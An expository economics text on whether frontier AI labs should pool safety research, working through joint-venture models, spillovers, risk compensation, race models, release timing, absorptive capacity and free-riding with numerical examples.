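Suppose two firms each pay a share s of their own research bill and 1 − s of the other's. If s is 1, each pays only for its own research. If s is 0.5, each pays half of both bills, which halves what a unit of research costs the firm that does it. In an information-sharing venture, the reward for research is 0.33, half the 0.67 in a combined venture. Halving the cost exactly offsets the smaller reward, so each firm, deciding alone, does as much research as it would in a combined venture. With n members and full sharing,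 the share needed is 1/n.

The same rule can suppress research. Suppose the firms agree to no extra sharing, so β stays at 0.2, and set s at 1.5. Each firm then pays the full cost of its own research and gives its rival another half of that amount. This makes research 50 percent more expensive for the firm doing it, so both cut back from 5.7 units to 3.6, the level of the research cartel. The payment terms of an agreement therefore indicate whether partners are encouraging safety research by reimbursing each other for it or suppressing it by charging each other for it.

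Katz thought there was little danger that a venture would slow innovation as long as members remained free to do their own research. A charge on research would then be hard to sustain, because a member could avoid it by doing the work outside the agreement.

Katz also considered firms that share results but not costs, by licensing their innovations to each other royalty-free. Katz found that this lowers innovation with any number of firms, even though it makes research more efficient. Industry-wide agreements that also share costs tend to be most useful when product competition is weak, when research would leak anyway, when partners can share a large part of their results, and when the work is basic research rather than product development. Safety research at frontier labs seems to meet some of these conditions, but competition between the labs is not weak.

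### Why two ventures can be better than one

Even if a combined venture is the best of the four regimes, it is not always best for every firm in the industry to join the same one. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that splitting the venture lowers prices in some circumstances, and that exactly two competing ventures are best in those circumstances.

A four-firm Cournot industry with b = 1 and no leakage outside ventures shows why. If research lowers one firm's unit cost by one, that firm's output rises by 4/5. If all four firms belong to a single venture and all their costs fall by one, each firm's output rises by only 1/5, because its rivals have improved just as much. The total gain across the venture is again 4/5. With two ventures of two firms each, research that lowers one venture's costs by one raises each member's output by 3/5, for a total of 6/5.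 Each venture's incentive is therefore 50% larger than the single venture's, because its members share research with each other and still have rivals to outcompete.

Leakage between the two ventures weakens this advantage. With spillovers in spending, the advantage disappears in a four-firm industry at β = 0.5, and above that level the single venture does more effective research. With six firms, the threshold rises to 0.67. With only two firms, a split never helps because it leaves each firm on its own.

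Two ventures pay for two research programmes, and that cost must be weighed against the lower prices. The argument for two ventures also assumes that research wins customers from rivals. If labs' safety findings do not, a second venture adds cost without adding much incentive to do the research. Even then, a single industry-wide consortium is not necessarily the best design, and such consortia are rare. None of the 27 cooperative research agreements in a review cited by Atallah included a whole industry.

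### What the combined venture takes for granted

The comparison is slightly biased toward the combined venture because independent firms in these models cannot trade their discoveries. In practice, a firm can license an innovation after making it. Katz and Ordover warn that ignoring this licensing gives advance agreements too much credit for the benefits of sharing, and they note that in theory such agreements can even spread results less widely than later licensing would.

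A more serious difficulty is that the firms have to keep both parts of the agreement, the joint research levels and the sharing of results. Each member would gain by doing less research than it promised, and if the research levels cannot be enforced, the firms are left with sharing alone. Sharing may be just as hard to enforce. Ferrett and Poyago-Theotoky, in *Horizontal Agreements and R&D Complementarities*, point out that nobody can describe research results precisely before they exist, so a court may be unable to tell whether a firm has handed over what it owed. They cite BP and the Atlantic Richfield Company, which told American regulators that more than twenty years of contracts had failed to get them to pool information at the Prudhoe Bay oil field in Alaska. The regulators approved their merger in 2000, partly for that reason.

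If firms still set research levels jointly but fail to share information, they are left with a research cartel. In both tables, with β at 0.2, if either joint decision-making or sharing breaks down, the firms have less effective research than if they had never cooperated. An agreement to pool safety research would therefore need some way to check both what each lab contributes and what it discloses.

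The models also assume that firms cooperate only on research. Katz and Ordover list several ways cooperation could spread further, from joint production to conversations about prices. Even the rule for splitting the research bill can reduce output. If each member's share rises with its sales, every sale costs it more, so it will want to sell less. If the members of the combined venture in the first table's model also set output together, effective research would rise from 14.3 to 16.7 and each firm's profit from 357 to 417. But the price would rise from 57.1 to 66.7, higher than in any of the four regimes, including the one with no cooperation.

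## How the theory changes when the research is about safety

The models so far treat research as a way to cut production costs. A cost saving helps the firm that makes it and takes business from its rival. Safety research can do the same, but it also changes the chance of a disaster that would harm every lab, and some of it makes AI models more capable. Safer methods may also lead labs to develop faster, a possibility that the cost-cutting models leave out.

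### Who gains when one lab's model becomes safer

Suppose a lab finds a better way to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. A major attack could frighten customers and governments away from the whole industry, so rivals gain from the discovery even if they never learn how it works. This benefit is separate from the spillover rate, β, which measures only the knowledge that reaches rivals and would be 0 if the lab kept its method completely secret.

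A safety discovery can hurt a developer's rivals if customers care about safety. For example, a bank that worries about security may switch to the safer model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and good at driving.

Jensen and colleagues also describe how a lab can need more compute to stay safe as its models improve, and they call this extra compute a safety tax. In their model, a lab's safety level is proportional to X^α × p^(−θ), where X is the compute it uses for safety and p is its model's performance. The exponent α measures how strongly safety responds to compute, and θ measures how quickly safety falls as performance rises. If both are 0.5, for example, a lab that doubles its model's performance must also double its safety compute to stay as safe as before.

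Some safety research is commercially valuable because it reduces that tax. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses safer designs that may make a model slower or worse at reasoning, such as having it reason in a form that people can read. It recommends improving the performance of these designs, and adds that some design choices might improve both safety and performance.

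### A model with safety as a selling point

The following model is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from a published paper. Two labs, i and j, choose their safety effort, s. Lab i's payoff is

B(s_i + βs_j) − ρ(s_j + βs_i) − s_i²/2

The first bracket is lab i's effective safety, which is its own effort plus what reaches it from lab j. Each unit is worth B to lab i. The second bracket is lab j's effective safety, and each unit of that costs lab i ρ (rho) because customers move to the safer rival. The last term is the cost of lab i's own effort.

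A lab deciding alone gains B from one more unit of effort, but a share β of that effort leaks to its rival and makes the rival's product safer, which lowers the first lab's payoff by ρβ. It therefore chooses an effort of B − ρβ. Labs that decide together count the effects on both of them. One more unit of effort adds 1 + β units of effective safety across the two labs, and each of those units raises one lab's payoff by B and lowers the other's by ρ. They therefore choose an effort of (1 + β)(B − ρ).

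Joint decisions raise effort only if β is greater than ρ/B. In the cost-cutting model, the equivalent threshold was always 0.5. With safety research, the threshold depends on how much of one lab's benefit comes at the other's expense.

The table uses B = 10 and β = 0.5, and compares a case where a safer rival does little harm (ρ = 2) with one where it does a lot (ρ = 8). When labs share everything, β rises to 1.

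| | Effort per lab | Effective safety per lab | Payoff per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ρ = 2** | | | |
| Separate labs | 9 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| Joint budgets | 12 | 18 | 72 |
| Sharing everything, separate budgets | 8 | 16 | 96 |
| Sharing everything, joint budgets | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| **ρ = 8** | | | |
| Separate labs | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Joint budgets | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sharing everything, separate budgets | 2 | 4 | 6 |
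| Sharing everything, joint budgets | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If ρ is 2, every form of cooperation makes both labs' models safer. Sharing results without joint budgets lowers effort from 9 to 8, but each lab gets all of the other's results, so its model still ends up safer. If ρ is 8, every form of cooperation makes the models less safe, because the labs had been spending heavily to take customers from each other and cooperation lets them spend less.

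As in the cost-cutting model, both labs earn more by cooperating in either case, so their enthusiasm for an agreement does not show which case applies.

Sharing without joint budgets raises effective safety only if ρ/B is less than 1/(2 + β), a limit that always lies between a third and a half. So if a lab loses less from a safer rival than a third of what the lab's own safety is worth to it, sharing raises effective safety at any spillover rate below 1. If the lab loses more than half of that value, sharing lowers effective safety.

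### How shared danger and capability gains change the result

The loss ρ is a net figure, because a lab loses customers when its rival becomes safer but also faces less danger from its rival's model. If the reduced danger outweighs the lost customers, ρ is negative and each lab benefits from the other's safety. With ρ at −2 and the other numbers unchanged, labs choose an effort of 11 when they decide alone and 18 when they decide together. Sharing everything without joint budgets also raises effort, to 12, because each lab now wants its rival to have its results.

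Joint budgets would increase effort in this case even without leakage. The best candidates for pooling are therefore problems that could cause an industry-wide disaster but that customers hardly notice when they choose a model. Detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions may be one such problem. Preventing embarrassing or offensive answers probably is not, since customers notice the difference immediately.

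Capability gains have the opposite effect. If the technique in the table's first case also makes models more useful, adding 6 to the benefit for the lab that has it and 5 to its rival's loss, B becomes 16 and ρ becomes 7. Sharing everything without joint budgets then lowers effective safety slightly, from 18.75 to 18, whereas without the capability gain it raised effective safety from 13.5 to 16.

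But labs already do more of this research than of research with no commercial use, since it pays for itself by improving their products. It therefore needs a consortium less, and labs have more reason to keep it to themselves.

The illustration leaves out everyone except the two labs. A disaster could harm many people who never bought anything from either lab, so even the highest effort in the table may be far too low for society. The model also assumes that the labs' speed of development stays the same whatever they learn about safety.

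### Whether labs turn safety into speed

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. For example, a driver with a seatbelt may go a little faster. This usually removes only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but it may remove more of the benefit of safety research because labs are also competing with each other.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether safety breakthroughs will always make AI systems safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model through a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

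In the model, a company can build a more powerful system by accepting more risk. The breakthrough would make a system of the same power safer, but would also let companies build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. Competition pushes them to do that, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

An important exception is a company so reckless that it is already building the most powerful system it can. It can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so any safety improvement reduces risk. A moderately careful company can still speed up, so small improvements may achieve nothing, and only a large one is certain to help. This is a problem for pooled safety research, because the labs most likely to join are probably the more careful ones.

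Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found something similar for rival states. If states are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer may tempt them to use it, which weakens the benefit or even raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

An older model leads to a more hopeful conclusion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes a race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman devised in 2016. Each lab's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad losing the race is for a lab compared with a disaster.

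If the labs know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. If pooled research halves the speed a lab must give up for each unit of safety, the same lead allows twice as much safety, so safety rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 20 percent. The winner gives up as much speed as before, so there is no risk compensation.

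Bova and colleagues use this race to study a different kind of agreement, in which labs pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they pledge half, and value the donations as much as winning, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and safety again rises to 0.8. This agreement works because weaker rivalry over who wins the race makes labs safer, but weaker rivalry over whose product is safer can make them less safe.

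### Why two recent models disagree about speed

Gan finds that labs respond to more productive safety research by developing AI faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit over the range of improvements Gan tested. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

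The labs speed up because better safety research reduces what they gain by waiting. Each month of delay gives them more time to learn, but when they learn quickly, less danger is left to remove. Gan measures the benefit of waiting as the fall in cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, from one more month of delay. A racing lab waits only if the month lowers that total by at least 0.083. Labs bound by a common rule would wait for a reduction as small as 0.0025, about a thirtieth as much.

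Most of that difference comes from the contest to be first, and only 0.005 of it from the danger that each lab's speed creates for its rivals. In the scenario where every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the labs respond by spending all the rest on capability research and none on serving customers. Gan's 53.6 percent probability of catastrophe already includes that response. This result is extreme, partly because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers while they compete.

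In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress favours restraint. A lab can avoid danger completely by advancing at the same rate as the safety threshold. If that rate is a fraction g of the lab's maximum speed, the lab gives up only the remaining 1 − g, which shrinks as safety research speeds up.

Their formulas are simplest when the risk above the threshold is constant. Suppose a lab's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Holding back together is an equilibrium if the rate of disaster is at least (1 − g) × 1, and racing is an equilibrium if the rate is at most (1 − g) × 2. If the rate of disaster is 0.3, the labs cannot sustain restraint when g is 0.5, they may race or hold back when g is 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is 0.9.

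Gan therefore emphasises that better safety research reduces the danger a lab avoids by waiting, while Fudenberg and Koh emphasise that it reduces the progress a lab gives up by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model includes both effects, and that the second is stronger under their assumptions about risk. Which effect matters more for real labs may depend on whether there is a level of capability that they can recognise as safe.

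The effect of pooling also depends on whether it produces a steady stream of results or a single discovery. If labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model are holding back and a discovery suddenly raises the safety threshold, they race until they reach the new threshold and then slow down again. They end up with more capable models, and the risk is still zero. Only a lasting increase in the rate of safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain.

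Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider labs that can see a rival's model only some time after the rival has built it. At intermediate levels of risk, labs can sustain restraint only if this delay is short, because a longer delay lets a cheating lab build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Joint safety research could help if it let each lab see what the others' internal models can do, even if the research found nothing new.

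In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Publishing safety findings doesn't remove the contest in this way. Gan's result leaves out that, in practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read what they published. Still, the result implies that a safety technique that also reveals something about capabilities could reduce racing while weakening the incentive to do the safety research.

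### What labs do with the money they save

Pooling can also save money by removing duplicate work, and labs could spend the savings on either safety or speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between the two. In the model, it is very valuable to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, but spending less on safety makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives.

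More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In smaller markets they can also make it safer, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety. Above a critical market size, more resources make AGI riskier, and firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

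If savings from pooled research have the same effect as any other increase in resources, they should reduce risk when there are few labs and increase it when there are many. This is an inference from the model, which does not include joint research. Its main finding is that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can persuade rivals to slow down by convincingly committing to spend more on safety. But Gan finds that with three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps if it merely survives. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Below those levels, the others speed up.

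### Testing and release

Pooled research could also affect when labs release their models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product immediately or test it first. The first firm to release gains a larger market share. If a product released early turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it, but the product may already have done great harm.

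Suppose an immediate release loses money on average and tests are perfectly accurate. Firms maximising their joint profit would both wait for the results, but competing firms may both release immediately. Early release by both is more likely when their technologies are similar, because similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together, and an early lead is most valuable if the rival's product will also prove safe and become a serious competitor. Labs that adopt the same safety methods may become more alike in this respect, and a flaw in a shared method could affect all of them.

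Competition can also make firms more cautious than would maximize their joint profit. If tests are poor and the technologies are very similar, each firm may wait for its rival to release first and discover the problems. Choi and colleagues find that more accurate testing can make a race to release early more or less likely, so pooled evaluation would not reliably delay releases.

Even decisions that maximize joint profit are right for society only under certain conditions. In the single-firm version, the firm's interests match society's if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its customers' gains to its profit. For example, if customers gain as much as the firm earns, it should pay for half the harm. A firm that pays for too small a share will release too readily, and cooperation with its rivals would not correct that.

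### Evidence from people playing the race

Direct evidence on how people respond to safer technology in a race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put volunteers in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

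Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice, and players tended to follow an unsafe choice with one of their own. Players who had fallen behind took more risks than those in the lead. The statistical analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

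If labs behaved like this, a moderate improvement in safety might not make them much faster, so risk compensation would be small. But the players seemed more willing to take risks when the maximum was only 10 percent, though that difference was not statistically significant after the first round. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in the AI models everyone shares the danger. The findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis, after both preregistered predictions failed.

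### Cooperation or competition for trust

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made an early case for cooperation between labs in 2019. They argued that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than they would like, which makes responsible development a collective action problem. Bova and colleagues report that the three compared AI with several other industries and expected that existing competition law would not be enough on its own.

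Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified conditions that make cooperation easier. Companies need to trust each other and gain from cooperating, with little to lose if a partner breaks its word and little to gain by breaking their own. It also helps if everyone would suffer badly when cooperation fails. In the illustration above, the last condition corresponds to a low or negative ρ, where joint budgets raise safety effort.

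The usual reply is that competition can itself produce safety. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety, and customers pay more for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Amodei's hope of making AI companies compete on safety depends on the same idea.

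*To regulate or not* (2019) includes a simple version of competition for trust. Two developers share a market in each round, and a developer that skips precautions saves money and develops faster. But there is some probability that customers find out and stop using its product. If only one developer loses its customers, the other gets the whole market.

Suppose the market is worth 10 per round, precautions cost 1 and an unsafe developer works twice as fast. If both developers are safe, each earns 4. If one switches to unsafe methods and has a 30 percent chance of being discovered, it can expect to earn 4.7, so it gains by switching. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect only 3.3. Precautions are then also the better choice against an unsafe rival, with expected earnings of 5.7 instead of 3.8. In this example, competition encourages safety once the chance of discovery exceeds 40 percent.

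Customers therefore need to be able to tell which products are safe, and they need to care. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive and lasted for less time. Customers seldom know how safe a supplier's workplace is, and its accidents don't hurt them, so the study is weak evidence about safety that buyers can see. It is more relevant to AI risks that fall mainly on people other than the buyers.

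Where competition for trust does work, ρ is large, so joint safety budgets are more likely to reduce effort. Labs would do better to keep competing on the safety that customers can judge, and to pool research on catastrophic risks that customers cannot see or would not pay to reduce.

The developers could also cooperate in ways that strengthen competition for trust. If joint testing raised the chance of discovery in the example from 30 to 50 percent, each developer would choose precautions out of self-interest, and the two wouldn't have to agree on a budget. This would work only if customers saw the results.

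## Absorptive capacity: why members keep their own research

The models so far assume that a firm can use whatever leaks from its rivals without effort, as if it were "manna from heaven" (Kamien and Zang, 2000, *Meet me halfway*). But a bakery that gets a rival's notes on fermentation can do little with them unless someone there understands fermentation. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms build much of it as a by-product of their own research.

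The idea of absorptive capacity comes partly from studies of how individuals learn. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another one, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Learning is harder for a firm, because one employee who follows outside research isn't enough if her colleagues lack the background to understand what she passes on.

In a model that they first published in 1989, Cohen and Levinthal add together a firm's own research and the part of outside knowledge that it can use. With the letters changed to fit the earlier models, firm 1's usable knowledge is

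x₁ + φ(x₁) × (βx₂ + T)

As before, x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' research and β is the share that leaks. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The new term, φ (phi), is the fraction of the rival's leaked research and of T that firm 1 can use. It runs from 0 to 1 and grows with firm 1's own research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is the special case where φ is always 1 and T is 0.

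### Why spillovers can encourage research

Spillovers still discourage research by helping rivals, but in this model they also encourage it. The more knowledge leaks from rivals, the more a firm gains from being able to use it, and a firm can develop that ability only by doing its own research.

The second effect is stronger when learning is difficult, because what a firm can absorb then depends more on its own research. Rivals also have more trouble using what leaks from the firm, so it keeps more of the benefit of its research. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that spillovers can increase research on balance if learning is hard enough, especially if a rival's progress does little harm to the firm's profits.

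Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that even when spillovers increase research, there can still be less of it than society would want.

### The test on American business units

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using each unit's research spending as a percentage of its sales from 1975 to 1977. They combined these data with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how much various sciences and outside sources mattered to technical progress in their industry. The managers also rated how well firms could protect their innovations from rivals.

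Cohen and Levinthal had no measure of how hard knowledge was to absorb, so they assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less targeted to a firm's needs. They therefore expected firms to do more in-house research when basic science was more relevant to them. In one of their estimates, each extra point of relevance went with research spending that was higher by 0.19 percent of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08 percent of sales for an applied science. As they had predicted, the estimated effect was largest for knowledge from universities, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

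Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest the field was moving so fast that firms needed more research staff just to keep up. If so, the same should be true of AI.

The results on spillovers were more mixed. Protection from copying encouraged research more in industries that relied on applied science. This fits the theory, since firms in industries closer to basic science had more to gain from absorbing what leaked. In separate analyses of four industry groups, research rose with spillovers in two, chemicals and electrical equipment, but this result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the methods used. The researchers did not regard the analysis as a direct test of the model. The data also compare industries at only one point in time, and industries close to basic science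 may do more research for other reasons.

### When partners share everything but still have to learn

Absorptive capacity changes the comparison between sharing results and setting budgets together. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, adds it to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model by assuming that a firm that does x units of research can use a fraction ax/(1 + ax) of its rival's research, where a measures how much a firm's own research helps it learn.

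The table applies this formula to the earlier worked example (a market with a − A = 50, b = 1 and γ = 4), with the learning parameter set at 0.2. At this value, a firm that does 5 units of research can use half of what its rival knows, and a firm that does 15 can use three-quarters.

| | Research per firm | Effective research per firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing leaks** | | |
| Separate budgets | 6.3 | 6.3 |
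| **Full sharing, learning is effortless** | | |
| Separate budgets | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Joint budgets | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| **Full sharing, learning takes research** | | |
| Separate budgets | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Joint budgets | 5.9 | 9.0 |

In this example, firms that share everything but keep separate budgets cut their research in half if learning is effortless, but do slightly more research than if nothing leaked when learning itself takes research. In the second case, the main argument against sharing without joint budgets largely disappears.

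Joint budgets now reduce research from 6.4 units to 5.9. Each firm can use about 56 percent of its rival's research, which would be enough for joint budgets to raise research in the original model. But a firm's own research now lowers its costs both directly and by helping it learn, so it also takes more business from the rival. To make up for that, a larger share of research has to leak to the rival, and Grünfeld finds that the threshold rises from 50 percent to about 62 percent.

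In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) show that this holds far more generally. They compare the value to a firm of one more unit of its rival's research with the value of one more unit of its own. When absorbing a rival's research takes effort, the rival's unit is worth less and the firm's own unit is worth more, so the ratio of the first value to the second falls. In the example it is 0.45, below the usual threshold of 0.5. They also find that if absorbing is difficult enough, welfare is higher with separate firms than with a combined venture, even one whose members share everything.

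Joint decisions may still save money. *Cooperation or Competition in R&D When Innovation and Absorption Are Costly*, a paper in Wiethaus (2005), *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies*, considers firms that divide their budgets between inventing and imitating. Firms that decide separately spend more on imitation than cooperating firms do and, in most cases, more on invention too. But only cooperating firms divide the money in the way that achieves a given cost reduction most cheaply.

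### When the effect reverses

Grünfeld also shows that the need to learn from rivals does not always lead firms to do more research than they would without spillovers. In a large market, firms do so much research that they can already absorb most of what their rivals know. Another unit of research would help them learn little more, while their rivals could absorb most of it.

When the market in the example is three times as large (a − A = 150), each firm does 18.8 units of research if nothing leaks. With full sharing and costly learning, each does 15.9 units and can use 76 percent of its rival's research. Joint budgets then help again, raising research to 20.3 units.

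Grünfeld's own figures vary much more. With a learning parameter of 1, firms do 62 percent more research than without spillovers in a small market, and 44 percent less in a market a hundred times as large. But research costs so little in that version that the equilibrium without spillovers is unstable in the way Henriques pointed out, which makes it a poor benchmark.

In the model, a firm always does more research than it would if the same amount leaked but learning from it took no effort. The reversal in large markets also depends on the model's formula, which puts a ceiling on learning. In a fast-moving field, a firm that has caught up may need just as much research to stay caught up next year, so its incentive to learn might not fade in the same way.

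### Broad and firm-specific research

Leahy and Neary find it unsatisfactory that, in Cohen and Levinthal's equation, the fraction a firm can absorb depends only on its own research, however much there is to absorb. Kamien and Zang use a different equation, and also let firms choose what kind of research to do. Each firm first picks an approach, then a budget, and finally competes for customers. The approach, δ (delta), runs from 0 for broad research that any firm in the industry could use to 1 for research that is useful only to the firm itself. Firm 1's effective research is

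x₁ + β(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) x₁^δ₁ x₂^(1 − δ₁)

Suppose β is 0.5 and each firm does 10 units of research. If both approaches are completely broad, each firm's effective research is 15. If both are halfway (δ = 0.5), it is 11.25. If either firm's approach is completely specific, neither learns anything from the other and each has only its own 10. With both approaches halfway, a firm that cuts its own research from 10 units to 2.5 gets half as much from its rival, 0.625 units instead of 1.25.

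Kamien and Zang found that competing firms choose firm-specific research approaches to avoid helping their rivals, while members of a research cartel choose broad ones because they count each other's gains as well as their own. A venture that sets budgets jointly may therefore increase spillovers even without an agreement to share.

Wiethaus found a second equilibrium, in which competing firms also choose broad approaches. In a simpler version of the model, firms with fully broad approaches get all of each other's results, and each does half as much research as it would with a specific approach. Production costs and prices are the same in both cases, but profits are higher with broad approaches because the firms spend less on research. Choosing broad approaches therefore lets rivals avoid an expensive research contest without any agreement.

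As an example, Wiethaus cites Kwanghui Lim's finding that IBM, Intel, AMD, Motorola and other chip makers all chose copper to connect the parts of their circuits, although aluminium was also feasible. If frontier labs converge on the same safety methods, they may have found the best ones, or they may prefer an approach that lets them learn from each other and spend less.

The models differ on which research is hardest to absorb. In Kamien and Zang's model, a firm with a completely broad research approach can absorb its rival's research without doing any of its own. In Cohen and Levinthal's, general findings are the hardest to use because nobody has adapted them to the firm's problems. Kamien and Zang's model seems a better fit for partners who already work with the same tools. But those partners became familiar with the tools by doing research, and a firm that stops doing research will probably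 lose that familiarity.

### Complements or substitutes?

A firm's own research and outside research are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, found signs that they are complements. Firms got more patents for each dollar of their own research when other firms did a lot of research in the same areas of technology, and firms that did more research themselves benefited more. Leahy and Neary cite further support from industries in thirteen OECD countries and from a case study of drug companies.

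Most of this evidence is about knowledge that leaks between firms in general, not about members of a venture. *R&D spillovers through RJV cooperation* studies members of research joint ventures. It models firms' decisions to join together with the results, because firms that join may differ from those that don't. Members were better at absorbing technology from other firms and suffered less from rivals' competition in the product market. The second finding could mean either that members had become stronger competitors or that they were competing less hard.

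Joint research and members' own research can be complements without members spending more in total. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both at once. The two kinds reinforce each other, and sharing information within the venture also raises the amount of research firms do outside it. Joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total, so neither kind replaces the other in this model. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Hammerschmidt (2009) separates research aimed at inventing from research aimed at absorbing others' findings, and finds that the need to absorb counteracts free-riding. According to Grünfeld, an earlier version of that model showed that higher spillovers reduce inventive research but can raise absorptive research by enough to increase the total.

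Firms may also be able to build absorptive capacity in ways other than in-house research. *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) examines several, including ties to outside scientists. A lab with close links to universities might manage with a smaller safety team, though it would still need people who could apply what they learned to its own models.

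How much members must spend to absorb results may also influence what consortia work on. Cohen and Levinthal cite findings that cooperative ventures are more common in mature technologies than in fast-moving ones, and that those set up for basic research face growing pressure to pursue short-term goals. They suggest that members favour work whose results cost little to use. They warn that in a fast-moving field, a member's contribution to the venture is only part of what it must spend to benefit. A safety consortium might likewise drift towards ready-made tests and filters and away from harder questions about how models work.

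Suppose a safety pool produces 30 units of research and, as in the example with Grünfeld's formula, a lab that does x units of its own can use a fraction x/(5 + x) of the pool's. With 10 units of its own, the lab can use 20 of the pool's, for a total of 30. If it cuts its own research to 5 units because the pool now covers the subject, it can use only 15 of the pool's, so saving 5 units of work reduces its total safety knowledge by 10 units, to 20. The pool would have to grow to 50 units to make up the difference, and if the lab closed its safety team, no pool would be large enough. These numbers are invented, and the loss would be smaller for a finished tool that any engineer can install than for a method of interpreting a model's internal workings. But wherever using the results takes expertise, a pool cannot replace internal teams, because a lab that cuts its own safety team can use less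 of the pool's research, even if no other member withholds effort.

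## Free-riding inside a joint venture

The combined venture did well in the earlier comparisons because its members agreed on research levels and then kept to them. Real partners can write a sum of money into a contract and check that it arrives, but it is much harder to check whether a member sent good researchers or shared everything useful it knew. Each member can therefore free-ride, contributing less than its share while still enjoying the results.

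### How far members fall short

Suppose a venture has n members, and each unit of effort by any member is worth v to every member. A member that puts in e units bears a cost of ce²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A member deciding alone stops at v/c, where the next unit would cost it more than v. That unit is worth nv to the group, so the efficient level is nv/c per member. With five members, each puts in a fifth of the efficient effort.

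If v is 2 and c is 1, each of the five members gives 2 units and gets a payoff of 18. If each gave 10 units, each would get 50, so all five would sign an agreement to give 10. But a member that gave 2 while the other four gave 10 would get 82, so each would gain by breaking the agreement.

Adding members doesn't make anyone work less in this game. A sixth member also gives 2 units, so total effort rises, although it falls further short of the efficient level. Existing members would cut back if they had to divide a fixed prize among more firms, or if extra effort became less valuable as the total grew. A safety technique that every lab can use is not a fixed prize, but duplicated experiments could make extra effort less valuable.

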